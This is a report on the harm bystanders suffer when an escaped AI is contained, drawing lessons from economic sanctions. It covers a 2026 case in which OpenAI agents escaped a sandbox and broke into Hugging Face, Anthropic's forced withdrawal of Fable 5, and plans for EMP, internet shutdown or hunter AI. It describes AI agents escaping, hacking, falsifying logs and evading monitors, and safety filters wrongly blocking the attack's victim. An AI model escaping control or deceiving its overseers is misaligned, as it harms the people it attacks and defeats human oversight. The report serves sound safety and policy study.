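# Civilian harm from shutting down or isolating an escaped AI: what economic sanctions teach

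## Why stopping an escaped AI can harm bystanders

An AI agent is a program built on a large AI model that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as writing and running code, sending messages, opening accounts and paying bills. It runs on computers in a data centre, which are often rented. Suppose a company rents servers for an agent in a building where a hospital also keeps its patient records and a payment firm processes card purchases. The agent starts breaking into other organisations' networks, and the company can no longer stop it. Switching off the building would halt the copy of the agent running there, but doctors would also lose access to the records and shops would lose one way of taking card payments.

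An escaped AI is an AI system operating outside the control of the people responsible for it. Many writers call such a system a "rogue AI" and the situation it creates "loss of control", but they define loss of control differently. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, include any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses a stricter definition from the International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Under the stricter definition, an escaped agent that its operator can shut down by closing one account does not count as loss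 of control.

A containment measure is any step that stops or isolates an escaped AI, from revoking its passwords to cutting its electricity. These measures mostly act on the things an AI system needs to run, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Bystanders need nearly all of these too. Collateral harm is the death, illness or loss that bystanders suffer because of a measure aimed at the AI.

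### Six steps, from monitoring to the power grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), arranges the possible responses as a ladder with six steps. The ladder is meant for a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and the paper's example resembles the case above. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which rents space to many customers. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees while feeding its owners false logs.

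| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer of the model, or the firm deploying it | The AI hides what it does, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Revoking credentials, or voluntary disconnection from the network | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
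| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or is itself compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private firms must each close a path, and one open path may be enough |
| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

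Monitoring cuts nobody off. Other tenants may lose some privacy if investigators read traffic on equipment they share, but the hospital keeps its records.

Revoking credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program log in) affects everyone who shares them. If the cloud provider can identify the agent's own keys, revoking them may affect no one else. But in the Brown scenario, the agent creates new credentials under its owner's verified billing account, so no complete list of them exists. The provider might then have to close the entire account, which would also stop any legitimate work that the firm's staff and customers do through it. Hospitals whose systems the agent had entered might have to reset every login, locking nurses out until the resets were done.

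When a developer shuts down a model, the bystanders are its other users, who may live far from the data centre. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, describe AI as becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They also expect it to gradually displace human labour, which would leave fewer people able to take over when it stops. The extent of the harm depends on what the developer can switch off. Withdrawing only the version licensed to the offending firm would affect few people, while withdrawing a popular model everywhere could affect a utility's control room that had no connection with the escaped agent.

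Shutting a facility affects its other tenants, as American police raids in ordinary criminal cases have shown. In April 2009 the FBI searched a Dallas data centre run by Core IP Networks. Miller (2009) reported in *FBI Seizes Servers at Dallas Data Center* that agents appeared to have taken every server in the facility, which housed equipment for about 50 businesses. One of those businesses, Liquid Motors, managed inventory for car dealers and was not a target of the investigation. It lost all its servers and backup tapes and told a court that the raid had put it out of business, according to a press report shared on the mailing list Information Security News. Another report on the same list included telephone providers and a credit card processor among the firms hit by the Dallas raids.

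Matthew Simpson, the owner of Core IP, said that the seizure was affecting access to the 911 emergency number because most of his clients were telephone companies. His word is the only evidence for this, and he had reason to overstate the harm. A grand jury later charged him in the same affair (*Nineteen indicted in massive cybercrime conspiracy*, 2010).

In the second case, in June 2011, FBI agents looking for one customer of the Swiss web host DigitalOne raided a data centre in Virginia. The host's chief executive, Sergej Ostroumow, said they took tens of servers unrelated to that customer. International Business Times' *Web hosting firm says FBI took servers in raid* reported that the sites that went down belonged to publishers, smaller hosting companies and payment providers. Ostroumow counted at least 120 companies still offline 35 hours later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI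 raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011). The FBI declined to comment, so this too is one side's account. In both raids, unlike in a containment measure, the police carried machines away as evidence. An operator who switched off the wrong servers could switch them on again within hours, but would find it just as hard to tell quickly which machines belonged to whom.

Compelled network disconnection cuts a data centre's machines off from the internet but leaves them running. The carriers that move internet traffic and the exchanges where separate networks meet would have to do it, and each serves many customers besides the data centre. Blocking only the agent's own addresses would spare the other tenants. If the agent can change addresses, the sure way to isolate it is to block every path into the building. A hospital that stores its records there then cannot reach them,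 even though the server that holds them still works.

Electricity is the most widely shared system, and cutting it may affect the target least. Data centres keep generators and batteries, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which sites kept running after losing grid power. The US government relies on this ability. During a heatwave in July 2026, the Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on their own generators so that residents could have grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). A utility that can disconnect the data centre's own line does not need to black out the neighbours. But if it has to cut off a whole district, households there lose power immediately, while the agent has power until the generators run out of fuel.

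Losing large users suddenly also puts everyone else on the grid at risk. In July 2024 a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect at once. That left a surplus of 1,500 megawatts, and grid operators had to make emergency adjustments to prevent cascading failures, according to the Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration*. The surplus averaged 25 megawatts a site, so disconnecting one such data centre would probably not affect other users. An order to disconnect dozens at once could endanger them unless the grid operator has time to prepare.

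### Why precision falls and cost rises

Colgan and colleagues put grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most damaging measure. This is partly because other people share the infrastructure. A password can belong to the agent alone, but a building has many tenants, a network exchange serves many buildings, and a power line also supplies people with no connection to any of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the infrastructure needed for dangerous AI work has many other uses, and that telling dangerous from harmless activity on it may be hard. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training one, so, as the Brown paper points out, the sites that could house an escaped agent are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites where developers build models. Presumably more of them are ordinary rented premises with various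 tenants.

The other reason is that authorities reach the later steps only after the earlier ones have failed, which usually means they know less than they had hoped about where the agent is. The Brown paper describes four ways they could reach the last step. The developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the agent may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. A capable agent could bring about all four by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise give the order. Delay also helps the agent. Getting a court order under current US electricity law could take long enough for an agent to copy itself elsewhere, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026). Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling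 the plug is unlikely to work at all against an agent that moves faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order, so a shutdown could harm bystanders without stopping the agent.

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes: those that disrupt at most a single data centre, those that restrict critical infrastructure such as cloud regions and networks, and emergency shutdowns of power and production, which could interrupt food, water and medical supplies. He expects harm to bystanders to jump sharply after the first class, because an incident too big for one data centre probably involves many agents or copies, and closing two or three sites is unlikely to be enough. He also argues that once an AI is working against its operators, a measure has to stay in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone, since a dormant copy could start up again when service returns.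 For a hospital, the length of a shutdown may matter more than its breadth, because generators and paper records can cover a day much more easily than a month.

The order of the ladder is still only a rough guide to harm. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise, Miller and colleagues, 2026), written for a Georgetown University research centre, points out that every level has narrow and blunt options. A network operator can block one address or a great many, and a data centre operator can disconnect a single chip or the entire site. A carefully chosen facility shutdown could therefore hurt fewer people than withdrawing a widely used model, although it is one step higher on the ladder. The paper advises looking for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt the incident. Gruetzemacher's rule for the upper limit is that the measure should do damage of about the same order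 as the incident. Applying either rule requires estimating what happens to a population when someone cuts off systems it depends on, and the largest body of evidence on that question concerns economic sanctions.

### The comparison with economic sanctions

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that governments impose to change what a target does or to weaken the target. The United Nations Security Council can impose them on behalf of all member states, and the United States, the European Union and other governments also impose their own. The target may be a state and its rulers, an armed group, a company or a single person. Governments mostly act on the target indirectly, by forbidding the banks, traders, shippers and insurers under their jurisdiction to deal with it. An AI containment order would work in much the same way, through cloud providers, carriers and utilities.

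A population also usually stands between the government imposing sanctions and its target. Comprehensive sanctions restrict most trade or finance with a whole country, as the UN did with Iraq in 1990, in the expectation that economic pressure will reach the country's leaders. Targeted designation instead lists a specific person, firm or object and forbids dealings with it. Revoking one agent's credentials resembles designation, while cutting a district's network or electricity resembles comprehensive sanctions.

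Some proposals for dealing with escaped AI resemble financial sanctions, though they don't use the word. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests denying such systems resources through strict identity checks at cloud companies, online financial services and online work platforms. It also mentions shutting down parts of the electrical grid as a possible last resort.

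Sanctions are a useful comparison because in both cases the target depends on the same systems as civilians and may have better reserves than they do. A government under embargo can ration, smuggle and tax what gets through, much as a data centre can fall back on its generators. The comparison is imperfect, mainly because sanctions put slow pressure on people who can decide to give in, whereas containment has to stop a machine, perhaps within hours.

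Research on sanctions also has terms for things that could reduce or worsen the harm a shutdown does to bystanders. A humanitarian exemption, or carve-out, permits otherwise forbidden dealings so that food, medicine or aid can get through. The equivalent in a network shutdown would be an allow-list, which names the services or users that stay connected while operators block everything else. Overcompliance means refusing lawful dealings for fear of breaking a restriction. A bank overcomplies when it closes a charity's account because the charity works in a sanctioned country. A cloud provider would do the same if it dropped every customer whose software behaved a little like the escaped AI.

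Elite capture is the diversion of relief, scarce goods or exemptions to the powerful. After a long power cut, for example, well-connected firms might get generator fuel before clinics do. Excess deaths are the deaths above the number expected had the event not happened. Researchers have to estimate the expected number from earlier years or from similar places, and the choice of baseline can change the toll a great deal.

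## Two AI withdrawals in the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies had to switch off models at short notice. OpenAI acted after some of its agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. Anthropic acted because the US government ordered it to restrict two models, neither of which had escaped. Both companies used only the lower steps of the Brown ladder, revoking credentials and shutting down models, and nobody had to close a data centre or cut power. The Anthropic case is better evidence of what users lose when a model is withdrawn, because the public was using one of the two restricted models, while the OpenAI case mostly shows how long it takes to stop escaped agents.

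### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents got out through flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They broke in to look for them, partly by using login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. According to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026), 1,200 agents posted on a makeshift message board they had set up inside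 OpenAI's systems, and more than 700 sought help from outside sites.

OpenAI's report gives most of the dates below. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from the company's own timeline, as summarised in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
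| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to the agents' test, but advise that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After the agents crash the package service, OpenAI takes it offline, revokes their credentials and rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and the agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's production systems until Hugging Face cuts them off |
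| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, finding one last version on 29 July |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents in early July but chose a narrow repair, rebuilding the package service. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, the agents had found another way onto the internet. OpenAI says the leaders handling the response did not yet understand the significance of the message board, although another team had noticed it in May. Shutting down the research model then would have lost OpenAI some research time, but it probably would not have harmed the public, since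 only a small number of OpenAI staff used the model.

The second response was broader but still took days. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained control of a machine in OpenAI's research cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security tools. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and temporarily blocked every job in that research environment from outside networks. They found the last version of the model ten days after the alert, although it was on OpenAI's own systems. Finding copies on other companies' computers would presumably take longer.

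### What the attack cost, and what the response cost

The attack itself seems to have done little damage to Hugging Face's users. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to concern the test or a related one, and the attack affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

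The response created some work for users. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Replacing a token takes one person a few minutes, but any program that still has the old one stops working. Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption this caused" but listed no outages, and neither company published an estimate of the time or service that users lost.

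Hugging Face's own investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. The filters had treated the victim of an attack as an attacker, an error much like overcompliance. Hugging Face had a substitute and the skill to use it, but a hospital's IT department might have had neither. OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that it had since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. This was in effect an exemption, but it came after the investigation had begun.

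OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. This is plausible, because the agents ran in a research environment separate from the commercial service, and the model that did most of the damage was never for sale. The agents also used a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, but OpenAI did not report withdrawing the commercial version. The response mainly disrupted research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause in research runs that could execute code or use internet tools, followed by a two-week halt to one kind of training for models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

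Outsiders have checked little of this. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. That period ended before OpenAI's main shutdown began. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Lawmakers in Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" within days of the disclosure. Members of Congress later asked OpenAI for a log of the hack, but OpenAI did not supply it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*.

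### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The main source for these terms is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, because the government had not published the order when Just Security examined it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts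 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same ones, but complied. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, who could still lawfully have used them under the order as Anthropic describes it. The result was the same as overcompliance, but it happened because Anthropic had no list of permitted users and no time to make one.

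Withdrawing a product was much faster than tracking down research copies. According to IsDown (2026), a website that collects companies' service notices, Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 00:50 UTC, about three and a half hours after the order arrived. The actual cut-off may have come somewhat earlier or later. Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, posted that it was revoking access for all users in all regions, as copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

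Customers got no transition period, but they had substitutes. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, as did competitors' models. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few of them could have built anything essential around it in that time. A model that hospitals or utilities had used for a year would be much harder to replace overnight.

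The best-documented effects are on software developers. Requests to Fable 5 through the web hosting company Netlify were failing by the next morning, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). Netlify marked the incident resolved two days later, although the model was still suspended, so service logs like this one can understate how long users lose access. A writer for the technology site ServeTheHome had a development project "stopped in its tracks" because the older Claude models were much less accurate for that work (ServeTheHome's *Anthropic halts access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

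Security teams also lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said many companies had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that a blunt restriction could slow repairs and divide teams that include foreign staff. More than a hundred executives told the government in a letter that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Many of them worked in the industry the order restricted, and neither they nor Gloster cited an attack that succeeded because a defender had lost access.

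There is even less evidence about hospitals and researchers. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote on the evening of the withdrawal that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it (quoted in CXM, 2026). He did not report that any patient was harmed, and a pilot normally runs alongside the existing way of working. Nadia Kadhim, quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, said the restriction "could" have far-reaching consequences for hospitals, energy providers and banks, but this was a forecast. No one appears to have measured the harm to patients, researchers or others who depended on the models.

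Foreign users were in a weaker position than Americans, though both lost access on the same evening. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that a dispute inside the United States can cut off customers abroad who have little influence over it. It added that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulations, so customers may have no remedy. It advised businesses to find out which of their essential processes would fail if a model became unavailable with 48 hours' notice or less.

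Some people who had switched to the older models had trouble with those too. On 23 June, several Claude models were returning more errors than usual, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Extra demand from people switching could have contributed, but IsDown logged similar faults on several days before the withdrawal. It was also unclear when the suspended models would return, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had to correct its report that Fable 5 was back around 18 or 19 June.

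Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Anthropic did not name them in its announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were chosen for their need or their influence. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, although customers using it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme were still waiting for Anthropic to agree wider access with the government.

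Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the filter blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government research. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 days of suspension and told businesses not to expect a simple return to normal.

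### OpenAI's automatic shutdown and false alarms

The agents in the July incident did much of their damage while people were still working out what was happening. OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring, which examines a model's actions and its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a task). Simple detectors run constantly and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. If the reviewers find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. OpenAI expects the staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

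In June, the staff on call let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe, they would have had to show that it was false to keep the test running. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown could have saved most of the five and a half hours lost on 19 July, but it would also remove the person who might recognise a false alarm.

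OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, including its ability to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident.

There is little evidence on how often such a monitor would stop legitimate work. An earlier OpenAI system reviewed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over about five months and raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. That is at most about one alert per 20,000 sessions. The system raised no alerts at the highest severity, so a shutdown reserved for that level would never have triggered. But a monitor may also raise few alerts because it misses things, and IT Brief UK reported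 that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how often this one did.

Anthropic's tests suggest that monitors can often miss attacks. Its monitors had ten attempts at catching each of 40 simulated attacks. They never caught 20 of them and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Making a monitor more sensitive would catch more attacks, but it would usually produce more false alarms, as Fable 5's new filter did. Even a very low error rate adds up on a large service. If customers ran ten million agent sessions a day and a monitor wrongly stopped one in 100,000, it would interrupt 100 legitimate jobs a day.

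The harm from a false alarm depends partly on whether the user can restart the agent. OpenAI already stops some customers' agents automatically, and its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the system can flag legitimate activity. The guide offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, and stopping one does not undo what the agent has already done. A clinic's agent stopped while moving appointments to a new calendar could leave half of them in the old one. When OpenAI tested a long-running model internally, its own staff could inspect a paused session and continue it if the alarm was false, according to the company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had made the first version of that monitoring system deliberately cautious and then adjusted it to interrupt people less.

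The other factor is how much stops at once. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company's account. OpenAI describes tools for its research tests that can likewise stop selected agents, workloads or types of test. A false alarm at that scale would mostly waste OpenAI's own time. If a company let an automatic system withdraw a released model, one mistake could cut off every user within minutes, with even less warning than Fable 5's users had in June.

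## Plans for an AI that has spread worldwide

OpenAI needed ten days to find the last copy of its research model on its own systems. An AI that had copied itself to computers in many countries would be much harder to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for switching off a dangerous system: people must notice the danger in time, be able to reach the machines involved, and be able to stop them without creating a greater hazard. All three conditions could fail if the AI had copies around the world.

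Experts disagree about how near this danger is. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Vishal Misra, a computing professor, replied that the agents in recent incidents had done what their developers trained them to do, in poorly secured test environments.

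The most detailed study of last-resort measures is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which examines a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI sent against the escaped one. Vermeer chose these options because they could reach the whole world and the United States might be able to carry them out quickly and alone. He assumed an AI that threatened the survival of the US government or of humanity, and left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

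### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

One plan is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the ground to destroy the computers and communications equipment that the AI needs. The explosion sends an electromagnetic pulse over a wide area. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and antennas, which can reset the attached electronics or damage them permanently. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts into an antenna one centimetre long.

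An electromagnetic pulse might not disable the AI's hardware. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the field inside to a tenth, and concrete and masonry also weaken it. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. But long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so the power lines that serve everybody are vulnerable. A pulse could therefore black out households while leaving much of the AI's hardware intact, although the loss of grid power might eventually hamper the AI too.

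One explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The attacker would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Even without retaliation, people would lose the power, telephones and computers they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. Vermeer expects "massive collateral damage" but does not estimate deaths. He concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would do less harm if authorities knew where the AI was running.

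### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from copying itself and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it.

One plan is to attack the internet's routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the largest networks all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of most of these companies at the same moment, and many are outside the United States. Automatic monitoring might also reverse the changes. Even if the shutdown worked, a capable AI might build new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

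Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as a hospital's web address into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so Vermeer thinks this may be the easier approach. Many other computers keep copies of the records, but most lookups would probably fail after about a day. However, software can use the numbers directly, so an AI that had stored them could carry on even when a nurse who typed in the hospital's address would get an error.

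Governments could also cut physical connections. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchanges, and more than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. But traffic is concentrated; by one 2016 estimate, 50 to 70 per cent of it passed through data centres in one Virginia county. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still work. Vermeer considers complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

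Vermeer lists financial systems, public safety, traffic control and the industrial control systems in critical infrastructure among the functions that depend on the internet. He expects a shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's well-being, depending on which functions stopped and for how long. He again gives no figures. All three methods would also leave existing copies of the AI in place. People would have to find and delete them without using the internet, which would probably prolong the outage.

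### Sending other AI after the escaped one

Vermeer's remaining option is to release software that spreads from computer to computer as the escaped AI does. "Digital vermin" would use up computing power to leave less for the AI, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the escaped AI. In 2025 he judged these tools more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and less destructive to infrastructure, but called them highly speculative. Both would need to break into computers and stay there. OpenAI's agents did much of that at Hugging Face eight months later, but they were not competing with another AI that was trying to remove them.

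The tools could harm bystanders because they would run on other people's machines. If an escaped AI had infected a hospital's computers, digital vermin would slow them down further. Vermeer would prefer the vermin to have an off switch but treats it as optional, partly because the escaped AI might find and use it. Without one, the vermin could keep slowing computers after the emergency ended.

The operators of a hunter/killer AI would have to keep control of it, but the limits they imposed might leave it too weak to beat an escaped AI that had none. Governments could give it an advantage by running it on whole data centres, while the escaped AI would have to steal computing power. If those limits failed, the operators would have two escaped AIs to deal with.

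Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by sending tool AI first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. He doubts that even this would be enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, published four months earlier, expressed similar doubt that anyone could shut down an AI that had spread to personal computers. Vermeer advises preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand, so that each could respond locally with less damage.

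### How officials responded in RAND's exercise

RAND has also examined how officials might choose among such measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes a two-hour exercise that was run four times, beginning in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

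The exercise had two parts. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, the groups learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

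In the first part, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they suspected terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If they suspected an AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

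Participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They considered these "no-regret" responses, but isolating the wrong data centre would still harm its tenants. When participants could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive prevention, even if it was disruptive.

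All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the attackers might have infected, but questioned whether the government could do it. To avoid shutting down everything, they asked which systems were riskiest. They had no answer, so they turned to the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors to decide what to protect or unplug. That list includes health care, energy and food, so unplugging systems in those sectors could hurt the people the participants wanted to protect. The groups also asked how their emergency measures would affect society, and wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care.

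All the groups wanted to counterattack once they knew an AI was responsible. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two groups that discussed advice to the public, some participants thought civilians might be asked to destroy dangerous devices, while others warned that civilians might destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

Exercises like this cannot show how likely such an attack is. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, criticises the AI companies' own rehearsals for a catastrophe, arguing that the news media treat the scenario as evidence of the threat and that the usual script assumes the public will panic. The RAND exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know before ordering a shutdown. Even there it may be optimistic, because the participants learned for certain after a week who the attacker was,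 while real officials might have to decide without ever finding out. Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions but do not list what each group finally recommended to the president.

### Circuit-breakers and deliberate escalation

Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's study, published his own framework in May 2026. Besides his three classes of measures, he separates accidents from cases in which an AI deliberately works against human control. In an accident, for example, many trading agents might drain a market of money by reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene. The table gives his main examples.

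| Class | After an accident | Against an AI that resists control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: disrupts one data centre at most | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points where a person must approve an action | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: restricts critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing, a coordinated international response |
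| 2: shuts down critical infrastructure widely | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production |

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they pass safety limits. The interruption breaks the chain of reactions, so operators can investigate and restore service. Bystanders might lose a service only briefly.

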